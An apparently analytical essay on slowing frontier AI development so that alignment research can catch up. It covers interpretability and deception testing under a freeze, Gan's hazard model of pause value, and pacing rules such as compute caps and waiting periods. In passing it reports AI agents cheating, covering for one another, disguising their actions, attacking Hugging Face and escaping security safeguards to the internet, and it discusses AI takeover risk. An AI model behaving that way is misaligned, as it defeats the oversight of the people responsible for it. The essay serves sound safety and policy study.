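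Somebody objected that in about five years, bias in machine learning had gone from an obscure problem to one that nearly everyone acknowledged. Byrnes answered that agreeing there is a problem is the easy part. He wants AI safety to be like bridge safety, with established methods that the law requires and everyone follows, and he didn't think work on bias had come close to that.

His historical comparisons may be too gloomy for the present. A handful of companies train the most capable models, and they can change their practices quickly when they want to. OpenAI rewrote its rules for monitoring agents within weeks of discovering the attack on Hugging Face. Getting dozens of developers in several countries to do the same would take much longer, and inspectors would need longer still to learn to check whether they had.

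Political change also takes time. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) observes that relations between countries change quite often, so each extra year is another chance to reach an agreement that is impossible now. Public opinion can change even faster, as it did about covid in February 2020. A one-year delay might therefore lead people to agree to another.

### Research that needs something to study

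Nora Belrose, an interpretability researcher, argued the opposite in a 2023 debate about pausing AI. She said engineers make complicated systems safe by seeing what goes wrong, changing something and looking again. A pause would interrupt this feedback by confining alignment researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align pretty well.

Her evidence was the period before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, which she called the last "pause". Alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study, so they worked on theory, argued on internet forums and ran small experiments in simulated worlds. In her view, little of this proved useful. MIRI has said that its research programme failed, and Belrose considered Stuart Russell's work on "assistance games", in which a machine learns what a person wants by observing them, mostly irrelevant to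 modern neural networks. She credited the real progress to methods that came with language models, such as training on human feedback. She expected a new pause to bring another "winter", in which plausible but false ideas would become orthodoxy because nobody could test them.

She also expected a pause to slow safety research directly. Many safety methods make models more useful, so a government enforcing a pause might insist on approving each project first, much as regulators do with medical trials. For example, better ways for people to supervise an AI on hard tasks would improve both its safety and its abilities, and an official would have to decide whether to allow them.

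The history is weaker evidence than it looks. Very few people worked on alignment before 2020, so a shortage of researchers may partly explain the lack of results. More importantly, those researchers had no suitable system to study, whereas researchers in a pause would keep the models they already had. In her own essay, Belrose stresses that developers can read and change every value inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain. That access should give researchers plenty to do with existing models for a long time.

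Some people go further than Belrose and doubt that anyone can make progress on alignment before dangerous AI exists. One of them asked Byrnes how much progress people had made on flight before they had aeroplanes. Byrnes replied that Enrico Fermi thought of control rods before he built the first nuclear reactor, and that the rods worked. The critic answered that turning the idea into a working rod was probably more than 99 percent of the work.

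They may both be right. Byrnes himself wouldn't be surprised if 90 percent of the useful hours of safety work came at the end, in a frantic rush he calls "Endgame Safety". That rush will happen whether AGI comes in 5 years or 50. A delay helps with the other 10 percent, which he hopes includes conceptual work that takes a lot of calendar time.

### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei, the head of Anthropic, now wants to slow down, and his reason is almost the same as Belrose's reason for not slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that year couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of much deception. He says studying their alignment risks was like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He calls current models an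 "almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and what goes wrong otherwise. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to advance alignment.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but asks for development slow enough to steer. Two events of 2026 made this urgent for him. AI began to advance much faster around the summer, which he attributes mainly to its growing role in building its successors, and then Hugging Face was attacked. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents that was no worse aligned but more capable could take over much of the internet's computing power.

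His bacteria comparison understates how useful the models of 2023 were for safety research. GPT-4 could not have organised hundreds of copies of itself to attack a company, but researchers have learned useful things from weak models. For example, the training methods that Anthropic's agents developed on small models also helped on larger ones.

If the models of 2023 were bacteria next to those of 2026, the models of 2026 may also be bacteria next to a superintelligence. Someone could then argue at every stage that the next model will be the informative one, and never find a good time to slow down. Amodei's argument holds only if the important failures are already present, at least in a mild form. Some clearly are, since agents have cheated, covered for one another and tried to disguise what they were doing. Nobody knows how many other failures will appear only in stronger systems.

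In 2022, Grace collected several versions of the argument for waiting. One is that safety work is best done just before the dangerous system, so developers should get as close as they can, stop, and do it then. A more pessimistic version is that early safety work is nearly useless, so an early delay does no harm but gains little. Another is that people can slow progress only by a limited amount and should save that for when researchers have better models to work with. A fourth is that going fast now makes progress smoother or leaves less room to speed up later, which would mean more time with informative but not yet dangerous AI. She found all of these plausible but thought each could easily be wrong.

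### Three fields under a freeze

These arguments are easier to judge for particular kinds of research. This section considers a hypothetical pause in which nobody trains a model more capable than those of December 2026, but safety researchers can do anything they like with existing models.

Interpretability research would probably benefit from slower AI progress. Researchers understand only a small part of what happens inside current models, and a slowdown would let them study the same networks for years. Companies now replace their models so quickly that a careful six-month study is about an old model by the time it comes out. Much of the work can be done in parallel, and Soares's clearest example of research that divides easily is a large number of people studying one artificial mind. Some of the work is serial, since somebody has to find a good way of describing a network before others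 can apply it.

Interpretability has also needed capable models in the past. A commenter on *a note about differential technological development* points out that people can make little sense of the parts of a small network trained to read handwritten digits, but can understand most parts of a larger network trained on varied photographs. Waiting for a better model was worth it in that case and might be again, but researchers still have much to learn from the models they have.

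Tests for deception depend more on capability, because a model has to be able to deceive before anyone can check whether a test catches it. A freeze in 2020 would have left researchers in this field with almost nothing to do, but they would have plenty to do during a freeze now. They could find out how much of a model's good behaviour depends on its suspecting that it is being tested, which is still unclear for Mythos 5.2. They could also train models to hide a goal, give them to a second team that doesn't know the goal, and see how often that team finds it. Eventually they would have tests that caught every deception the frozen models could manage, but they would need a more capable model to find out whether the same tests worked on one that was better at deceiving.

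The theory of agency is the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and pursue them. It doesn't need frontier models, so it would advance under a freeze at any level of capability, and Soares thinks it contains much of the serial work. He is fairly relaxed about it speeding up AI, partly because its researchers are unlikely to publish record-breaking models. Belrose's complaint is most persuasive here, because theorists can work for years in the wrong direction if nothing corrects them, and a freeze gives them more years without guaranteeing correction. Today's models would help a little, since theorists could test a theory on them as examples of agents and they are capable at mathematics.

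The claim that safety research needs frontier models is about half true. Much of the research needs only models that are good enough to show the problem being studied. For several important problems, the models of late 2026 are good enough, and researchers would gain more from another year with them than from a newer model.

### Early, late or slow

A pause in 2015 would have helped little besides the theory of agency, whereas all three fields could use one at the end of 2026. An extra year helps purely serial work equally whenever it comes, provided people start early enough to use it, but it helps empirical work much more if it comes late. That favours a late pause, unless the field is too small or too confused to begin its long projects without an early one.

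Ord gives another reason to prefer later work, which he calls nearsightedness. People see distant dangers poorly, so they may spend years on the wrong problem, or on something that better tools would have made easy. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. He advised people to spend the decade to 2024 mainly on building up the field and choosing its direction, and to leave most of the direct work until afterwards.

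Saving the slowdown for later makes sense only if slowing down now would make it harder to slow down later. *Slowing AI* argues that it mostly wouldn't, because a policy that slows dangerous AI today makes similar policies more likely in future. The exception is a leading company's head start over its rivals, which it can use only once.

The late strategy also requires people to recognise the last safe moment and then stop. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could be able to take over within 6 to 12 months, and that he wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. If he is right, waiting for better models to study is no longer a good reason to put off slowing down. If the danger is several years further away, a pause now would still help with interpretability and tests for deception, but researchers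 would miss some of what they could have learned from later models.

A gradual slowdown avoids having to choose when to pause. *An ai slowdown is better than a pause* proposes that the amount of progress the world saw in 2025 should take 5 to 10 years. Researchers would have five to ten times as long with each level of capability, and they would still get new models. If superintelligence were three 2025-sized steps away, it would take 15 to 30 years to arrive, so even one of Soares's 25-year projects might be finished in time. Belrose's objection would be much weaker, because the feedback would continue, though more slowly.

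New models matter for some work that is not research in the narrow sense. *The Pacing of the Frontier* lists uses for slower development, including much better interpretability, a science of how AI behaviour develops, and well-funded independent auditors with a lot of practice overseeing AI companies. Interpretability could benefit from a complete freeze, but the auditors would have little to practise on unless companies kept training and releasing systems.

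Anthropic tried a small version of this in November 2026. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the company's announcement that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve alignment and the security of its model weights. A commenter there adds that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capability to safety work. This gives safety research more people as well as more time, and researchers can still use the existing models. Six weeks is enough to fix a known fault or run another round of tests, but not to develop a new theory.

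People who want a slowdown disagree most about how long it would have to last. Amodei thinks a year or two could make a big difference. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks getting the risk very low would take many years, even with AI helping with the research. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) says people are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. Amodei's figure is reasonable if most of the remaining work is experiments that many researchers can run at once on models like today's. If the field has to replace its basic ideas first, even the many years Lifland expects may be too few.

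## How much risk a slowdown would remove

Comparing Amodei's year or two with Lifland's many years requires converting months of delay into a probability of catastrophe. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University, models this conversion for a single AI company. Nobody has measured the most important number in the model, so it is more useful for showing what the probability depends on than for estimating it.

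### State hazard and step hazard

The catastrophe in Gan's model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The hazard is the risk per month of losing control, as long as people still have it. Adding up the hazard of every month gives the cumulative hazard, H. Twelve months at 0.01 each, for example, make an H of 0.12. The probability of catastrophe is then

P = 1 − e^(−H)

or about 11 percent. P is a little smaller than H because the catastrophe can happen only once. The gap widens as H grows, and a 75 percent probability corresponds to an H of 1.386.

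Gan splits the hazard into two parts, using a distinction that the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew in 2014. State hazard is the danger of keeping a system of a given capability in use. Each month gives the system another chance to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a more capable system whose behaviour nobody knows yet. It depends on how far capability advances, not on how long the advance takes.

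Call capability F, the state hazard per month h(F), and the step hazard per unit of capability k(F). Without any safety research, the hazard in a given month is

h(F) + k(F) × speed

where speed is how much F rises per month. A company that halves its speed halves its monthly step hazard but needs twice as many months, so the total step hazard stays the same. The monthly state hazard doesn't change, so twice as many months means twice as much of it.

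For example, suppose a company wants to advance by 10 points of capability. The state hazard is 0.01 a month throughout, and the step hazard is 0.02 per point. At one point a month, the cumulative hazard is 10 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.02 = 0.30, which is a 26 percent chance of catastrophe. Halving the speed raises the cumulative hazard to 20 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.02 = 0.40, or a 33 percent chance.

### Adding safety research

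In Gan's model, extra months help only if safety researchers learn something in them. Gan calls what they have learned S, and measures it by how much protection it gives:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

Adding 0.69 to S halves both kinds of hazard, for the current system and every later one. The safety yield is the amount a month of research adds to S. Gan's main value for it is 0.086, so each month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard, and eight months remove about half.

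With this yield, the company in the example has an 18 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed and 17 percent at half speed. Slowing down now helps only slightly because the extra months of danger cancel most of the benefit. Delay works much better if it comes while the existing system is fairly harmless and most of the danger is still ahead.

### What a month of delay is worth

Suppose the company stops advancing for a month, continues its safety research, and then carries on exactly as it would have done. Let A be the cumulative hazard still ahead of it, m the knowledge it gains during the month, and w the state hazard of the system it already has. There is no step hazard during the pause. The month of waiting adds w to the cumulative hazard. The new knowledge removes a fraction of roughly m from everything still ahead, which saves mA. The net saving is

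value of a month = mA − w

Gan applies this to the takeoff period, which runs from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that dominates top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. At full speed, it lasts 18 months. Capability rises slowly for about a year and then very fast, because better models speed up research and the company's computing power doubles every six months. The company passes the halfway point only at month 15.1, and three quarters of the hazard comes after that.

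The chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, so A is 1.386 at the start. The first system is not very dangerous, with a w of about 0.002. The value of the first month of delay is therefore

0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 ≈ 0.117

A one-month pause would lower the probability from 75 percent to about 72 percent. The first system would have to be about fifty times more dangerous than assumed to make that month worthless, so the conclusion depends little on its exact danger.

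A 12-month pause multiplies all later hazard by e^(−12 × 0.086), or 0.356, reducing it from 1.386 to 0.493. The year of waiting adds 0.018, bringing the total to 0.511, which corresponds to a 40 percent chance of catastrophe.

Delay becomes less valuable later in the takeoff period. By about month 15, the harm from each month of waiting is 0.053, and the net benefit has fallen to 0.036. After month 15.9, waiting does more harm than good because the current system is so dangerous and so little hazard is left for new knowledge to reduce.

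That last result depends on the assumption that the danger ends with the takeoff period, perhaps because top-expert AI that is still under control can help align its successors. If the danger continues afterwards, a late delay is worth more.

Many people think 75 percent is far too high. Gan mentions the forecasting group Samotsvety, which put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. With the same yield, a 12-month pause at the start removes 63 percent of the cumulative hazard, whatever the starting level. It cuts a 25 percent risk to about 10 percent, and a 10 percent risk to about 4 percent. People who agree on how well delay works can therefore still disagree about whether to delay, because the pause lowers a 75 percent risk by 35 percentage points and a 10 percent risk by only 6.

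### Where the numbers come from

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes, among other things, that independent assessors estimate how much risk each company is running and that the government cap it. In its hypothetical example, assessors expect a full-speed takeoff to last a year and a half and to carry a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover. They think the cap could reduce this to around 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China. The group offered these numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

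Gan chose the yield of 0.086 because it makes a 12-month pause reduce the risk from 75 percent to 40 percent, so the model is not evidence that a year of delay would have this effect. Under the model, the judgement would be right only if safety researchers removed about a twelfth of the remaining danger every month for a year, with methods that still work on much more capable systems.

Gan assumes that the cap amounts to a 12-month pause, but the AI Futures Project's proposal would let companies advance whenever they had a strong case that it was safe. It would also give them reason to choose safer but more expensive designs, and to withdraw a model they had caught misbehaving. If measures like these account for part of the drop to 40 percent, a year of ordinary safety research achieves less than Gan's yield implies.

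In Anthropic's sandbox test of real models, rule-breaking fell from 39 to 3.1 percent of scenarios in five months. If the hazard had fallen as fast, the yield would be about 0.5 a month, six times Gan's figure. That estimate may be too high, because the test measures how often models show a fault that Anthropic already knew about. The chance of losing control also depends on faults that nobody has found, and these may not have become any rarer.

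### What the company does during the pause

In the 12-month pause that leaves a 40 percent chance of catastrophe, the company keeps using 5 percent of its computing power for safety research, as usual. It could also give safety research the 50 percent that it normally uses for capability research. Gan assumes diminishing returns, so eleven times as much computing power would make safety research only 2.16 times as fast, but that would still lower the chance of catastrophe to 15 percent.

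The company could instead use all its computing power to serve customers. Gan assumes that it would still learn at half the usual rate, for instance by studying the models in use, and the same formula then gives a risk of about 57 percent. A year's delay used only to serve customers thus removes 18 points of risk, and using it for safety research instead removes another 42, so how the company uses the year can matter more than whether it delays at all. Amodei likewise says that pacing must not be "an empty exercise" and that companies have to use the time well.

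### When to pause

If a pause of a given length would produce the same safety knowledge whenever it happened, the best time to pause would be the beginning, because that knowledge would reduce risk from then on. The AI Futures Project prefers to slow down late, because it thinks going too fast is most dangerous then. It also thinks extra time is more useful at that stage, when smarter AIs can help with alignment and governance.

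Gan tests this by changing two assumptions. In some versions, the yield triples over the takeoff period because better models make safety research more productive. In some versions, half of what researchers learn at the start no longer helps by the end. The table shows the results for a 12-month pause in which the company moves its research computing power to safety.

| Yield by the end of takeoff | Early knowledge that still helps at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at month 0 | Risk if it starts in the best month |
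|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting for better models helps only if the yield rises and early knowledge also fades. Even then, it gains about 3 points. If the takeoff period lasts 36 months instead of 18, it gains about 6.

Whether early knowledge lasts matters much more, because losing half of it doubles the risk that remains after the pause. This is a mild form of Yudkowsky's worry that methods will stop working on more capable systems. He expects them to fail much more completely, in which case an early pause would remove very little risk.

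### If safety research achieves nothing

If researchers learn nothing useful, S stays at zero, and a slowdown can only change how long people spend with each dangerous system. In that case, some ways of slowing down increase the risk.

One way to slow progress is to set compute floors, which are minimum shares of computing power that a company must give to its customers and to safety research, leaving less for capability research. In Gan's scenario, the floors stretch the takeoff period from 18 months to 30. They cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 16 percent if safety research is as productive as the fitted estimate, but raise it by 5.4 points, to about 80 percent, if safety research is useless.

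Another rule would let companies use only older models for capability research. Gan sets the required age to 21 months so that this rule also causes a year of delay. The rule then raises the risk by 16.8 points if safety research is useless. It raises the risk more than the floors do because it slows the late stages most, when the systems in use are most dangerous. An early pause doesn't raise the risk in Gan's model, because the company catches up afterwards with the computing power it has accumulated.

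The floors lower the risk unless safety research is close to worthless. They still lower it by 15 points at a quarter of the fitted yield, but raise it by 4.6 points at a hundredth, so the break-even point is somewhere in between.

Someone who is unsure of the yield can average over the possibilities. If they think the fitted yield and a yield of zero are equally likely, they should expect a 12-month pause at the start, with the usual safety research, to lower the risk from 75 percent to about 58 percent. That is still a large reduction, but only half of what would be expected from the fitted yield alone.

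### The minimum learning time

A government might promise to keep the hazard below some limit c in every month. At the end of the takeoff period, the company has its most dangerous system, with a state hazard of h(1) before any protection. To get that below the limit, researchers need enough knowledge that

S ≥ ln[h(1) ÷ c]

An AI company's safety researchers would learn fastest if the company gave all its computing power to safety. Dividing the knowledge they need by that rate gives the minimum time this learning would take.

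In Gan's scenario, the final system would have a hazard of 2.82 a month without protection. The limit is 0.0492, about 57 times lower, so S has to reach at least 4.05. With all computing power on safety, S grows by 0.236 a month, so this takes at least 17.2 months (4.05 ÷ 0.236).

Researchers need to learn the same amount under an early pause, a late pause or a steady slowdown, though they learn it at different times. The true minimum is longer than 17.2 months, because a company that spends everything on safety research never builds the final system. Raising safety research's share of computing power twentyfold, from 5 percent to 100 percent, makes learning only 2.74 times as fast. Serial research has a similar limit, since adding staff soon stops shortening the work.

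If there is also a deadline, the promise may be impossible to keep. Gan allows a year of delay, roughly the time the AI Futures Project thinks China would need to catch up if the United States halted, so the takeoff period can last at most 30 months. If the yield is less than 57 percent of the fitted value, the minimum learning time is longer than 30 months.

Gan describes one schedule that keeps both promises as long as the yield is at least 69 percent of the fitted value. The company does only safety research for a year, then follows its original development path a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it needs only an eighth of that power to keep up the original pace and gives the rest to safety. The chance of catastrophe is 8 percent at the 69 percent threshold and 2 percent at the fitted value. For yields between 57 and 69 percent of the fitted value, Gan doesn't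 know whether any schedule keeps both promises.

A monthly limit on risk can still allow a high total risk. A hazard of 0.0492 a month means a less than 5 percent chance of catastrophe in any one month, but a 77 percent chance if it lasts all 30 months. The limit can even increase the total risk. If the yield is a quarter of the fitted value, the company has to advance so slowly to stay under the limit that it finishes 52 months late, and the chance of catastrophe rises by 20 percentage points. A risk budget for the whole takeoff period would limit the total directly, though researchers would still need time to learn enough to stay within it.

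### Models in which waiting is dangerous

Gan credits the comparison between knowledge gained and danger endured partly to a 2021 model by Damon Binder. Binder asks when people should deploy a superintelligence that could protect them from other threats, such as engineered diseases. The superintelligence may destroy them if they deploy it too early, but waiting too long may give another threat time to do so.

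Let r be the chance that deployment ends in catastrophe, and b the yearly chance of extinction from other causes. The chance of surviving t years of waiting and then the deployment is e^(−bt) × (1 − r). Waiting improves this as long as 1 − r grows by a larger proportion each year than b. Suppose safety research lowers r by 10 percent a year and b is 0.1 percent. The best time to deploy is when r has fallen to

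b ÷ (0.1 + b) ≈ 1 percent

If r starts at 20 percent, that takes about 30 years. The best delay is much longer in Binder's scenario than in Gan's because waiting is much less dangerous. The danger in Gan's scenario comes from increasingly capable AI already in use, while in Binder's it comes from the rest of the world.

Binder also considers governments that care mainly about their own survival. A government that saw a 1 percent chance of its own destruction each year would deploy when r was still about 9 percent. A new safety technique that lowered r from 12 to 8 percent could therefore backfire, because the government would deploy a system that it would otherwise have held back.

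Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) go further in *Existential Risk and Growth*, arguing that faster technological progress usually lowers the chance that an existential catastrophe ever happens. Aschenbrenner had complained in 2023 that almost nobody was working on alignment.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument is about technology as a whole over the very long run. It starts from state hazard, the danger that comes with being at a given level of technology. If each level has its own danger, a civilisation that moves through the dangerous levels faster spends less time in them. They imagine sending the world back to 1924. The danger then might be lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if they repeated the century often enough, one of the standoffs would presumably end in disaster. They add that faster growth makes societies richer, and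 richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety.

A slowdown's effect on total step hazard depends on how that hazard varies with speed. If it is proportional to speed, as Gan assumes, slowing down doesn't change the total. But in slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider hazards that rise more than proportionally, so that running experiments at the same time is riskier than running them one after another. If step hazard rose with the square of speed, for example, halving the speed would cut the monthly step hazard to a quarter and double the number of months, so the total would fall by half.

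A slowdown would then reduce risk even if safety research achieved nothing, a benefit that Gan's model leaves out. This seems plausible for AI companies, which may start training the next model before they have found out what is wrong with the last one. It still wouldn't justify stopping altogether. *Strategy* (2026) quotes a passage in which Trammell and Aschenbrenner say the safest rate of growth is above zero as long as there is any state risk. In the abstract of the December 2025 version of their paper, they say this rate "may easily be high".

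These results are of little use for judging an AI slowdown, because they assume that everything affecting the danger speeds up or slows down together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out this limit with an example in which safety measures improve at a rate that doesn't depend on how fast technology grows. The hazard is the level of technology divided by (1 + t)², where t is time. If technology grows like the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard is 2, and civilisation has about a 14 percent chance of surviving forever. If technology grows like (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative hazard grows without bound, and that chance falls to zero.

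People who want an AI slowdown expect safety research to carry on while capabilities are held back, as in this example. Belrose's objection to a pause is, in effect, that safety research advances mainly when researchers get more capable models to study. If Belrose is right, slowing capabilities also slows safety research, and the extra months remove less risk than Gan's calculation suggests.

### How long a delay would have to be

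The table applies Gan's formula to longer pauses. Each pause happens at the start, with the usual amount of safety research, and the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent.

| Length of pause | Fitted yield | Half the yield | A quarter of the yield | No yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 40% | 57% | 67% | 76% |
| 2 years | 18% | 41% | 58% | 76% |
| 5 years | 3% | 14% | 37% | 78% |

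Amodei and Lifland could agree on the yield and still recommend very different delays, because a higher starting risk takes longer to reduce. Amodei has put the chance of things going really badly at 25 percent. That figure covers more than a loss of control, but if a full-speed takeoff carried this much risk, two years of delay at the fitted yield would reduce it to about 4 percent. Starting from 75 percent, reaching 5 percent would take nearly four years.

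Amodei and Lifland probably also disagree about how much risk each year of slowdown would remove. Amodei thinks the danger depends heavily on how carefully developers train, inspect and restrain their models, and he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. This suggests he thinks a year of careful work would remove a lot of risk. Lifland expects the work to take many years even with AI's help, which suggests he thinks each year would remove less. He also thinks the United States can't delay long enough by itself, because its lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown he considers necessary.

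In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an even longer delay, a worldwide halt that could last for decades. They think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They would lift the restrictions only under conditions such as a years-long track record of solving alignment problems and an established consensus that the methods would work on a superintelligence.

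Their case for such a long halt doesn't assume that it would remove a particular amount of risk. Nobody knows how hard alignment is, so they want governments to prepare for a long halt, which leaders could shorten if alignment research went well. They don't count on using AIs to speed up that research, because AIs able to solve the problem quickly may be too dangerous to build. Even if alignment turns out to be easy, they expect world leaders to want years to deal with other problems, such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power.

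This is a reasonable argument for having the option of a long halt, but a weaker one for halting for the full period. If the yield is as high as Gan's, the table shows that most of the benefit comes in the first two years.

But the table also assumes that every month of research removes the same share of the danger. If Soares is right that alignment depends on a few very long projects, research might barely reduce the danger for years and then reduce it enormously when one of those projects succeeds. A two-year pause could end long before then.

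## Ways to slow progress and the delay each buys

A pause is the simplest way to give safety research more time, but not the only one. Progress in AI depends on computing power, researchers and, increasingly, AI models that help those researchers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) points out that any rule that slows progress has to cut one of these inputs or make companies use it less efficiently.

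"Pacing" has become a popular term for rules to slow AI progress. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what the term means in practice, so opponents attack measures that supporters don't want, and supporters promise benefits that might never appear. The rules differ in what they restrict, what an inspector would have to check, and how a company could get around them.

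### Limits on computing power

The AI Futures Project's simplest proposal is a temporary pause in which companies may use their chips only to run existing models for customers. They could not train stronger models or run the experiments that lead to them. An inspector would have to confirm that no chips were training or improving models. Companies could prepare by generating training data in advance, and their staff could keep finding cheaper ways to run models, so they might move ahead quickly once the pause ended. The group sees a pause as a stopgap until better rules are ready.

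It next proposes minimum shares of computing power, for example 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research. That would leave 5 percent for capability research, so progress would slow but not stop. Auditors with extensive access inside the company would check that the customers were real. A company could still cheat by having an outside firm generate training data with the company's model and then buying that data, so the group would ban companies from buying such data or training on what customers do.

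The safety share is harder to check because a lot of research improves both safety and capability. The AI Futures Project would require companies to publish the code and results of everything they do with it, so a company that used it for capability research would fund the work alone while its competitors also benefited. However, companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less relevant to their real systems. The group would therefore start with about 5 percent, allow some secrecy, and raise the share once the arrangement worked.

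Larsen and Dean, who also write for the AI Futures Project, propose a cap on capability research instead. Each company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs into capability research and other work, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to verify. In their illustration, capability research falls from 64 to 19 percent of computing power, and the share used to serve customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would cause a one-year delay in the "intelligence explosion", the burst of progress they expect when AI takes over AI research. They don't expect a year to be enough, and would use it to set up a more lasting arrangement.

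Companies could evade the cap by hiding chips or mislabelling jobs. To make mislabelling harder, Larsen and Dean would count any job that improves capability toward the cap, even if it also improves safety. A strict cap would therefore limit some of the safety research the delay is meant to help.

A percentage cap also becomes looser as companies buy more chips. If computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, 15 percent of next year's total equals 60 percent of this year's. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests a fixed cap as one option, such as 10 percent of what companies use at the end of 2026.

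### Limits on models

Under a waiting period, a company may train a new model but can't use it for capability research until a set time has passed. This slows the loop in which each model helps build the next. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first and to let an agency extend the period. He compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

The inspector has to know which model did which research. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes one way to start the waiting period. The company sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the model's exact weights, and may use that version only for safety testing until the period ends. The rule would cover only models substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait. A company might evade it by claiming that a new model was only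 slightly better, or by passing off capability research as safety testing. annawang would penalise a company whose model turned out to be more capable than the company had claimed.

The AI Futures Project likes this kind of rule because it also delays when a misaligned model could sabotage research or pass its goals on to its successor. The rule has the largest effect if AI research speeds up sharply, so people who doubt such a speedup have less reason to oppose it. elifland and romeo (2026) find in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* that a cap on research computing power slows progress immediately, whereas restrictions on models have more effect later. They would combine the two if politics allowed.

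OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and better models score lower. Companies would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until people could understand and monitor AI better. Pachocki admits that the measure is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements made after pretraining, the first stage of training. Larsen, Lifland and Westover add that companies could game it, for example by building a very capable model that never uses the letter Z and so predicts ordinary text poorly (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

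### Limits on assessed risk

A limit on assessed risk targets danger directly, while the other rules all restrict a proxy for it. Such a limit slows a company only when the company can't show that its next step is safe. Amodei favours a version that would block companies from training or deploying models that reach certain levels of capability "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

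In August 2026 the AI Futures Project thought a well-run system of this kind would be the best option. Its drawback is that inspectors have to judge the risk, because they can't read it from a log of chips. In November, Westover argued on the group's blog that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Assessors would have to rely on disputed judgements while companies pressed them to approve. Westover thinks companies would probably carry on as before "with a stamp of approval".

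Westover also thinks such a limit could act too late, and compares it to braking only at the edge of a cliff. Even if assessors knew exactly where the danger began, stopping might take longer than expected. A company close to building a dangerous model might already have methods worth stealing, and would have a reason to avoid tests that could make its models look bad.

These are good reasons not to rely on risk assessments alone in 2026. Limits on chips or models are cruder, but an auditor can check compliance without determining how dangerous a model is. Risk assessments could still help a government decide how strict to make those limits.

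### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 and will experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from capability teams to alignment and related work, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet. Anthropic said no incident had prompted its delay.

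Lifland estimates that the six-week delay puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic didn't stop its other research, so its researchers can keep running experiments, improving existing models and looking for better training methods. When pretraining starts in January, the new model can use whatever they have found, so Anthropic recovers most of the lost time.

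Amodei calls the same six-week delay "very substantial". He says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks would be half the lead of a company three months ahead of its nearest rival.

Both claims can be true, because Amodei is describing how the delay might hurt Anthropic and Lifland is estimating how much later dangerous AI would arrive. Lifland's estimate is the one that matters for whether safety research has time to catch up. But the delay could still be useful if Anthropic secures its model weights before it has a more dangerous model to protect. The employees it moved can also do safety work long after January.

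A commenter on StanislavKrym's post about the announcement asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Disclosures like those Larsen and Dean propose would help answer this by showing whether Anthropic had moved chips away from capability research or only between kinds of capability research.

### What a waiting period buys

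Lifland estimates how waiting periods would affect two milestones. The first is a "superhuman AI researcher", which matches the best human AI researchers and fully automates AI research. The second is "top-expert-dominating AI", which can automate nearly all white-collar work and marks the end of the takeoff period.

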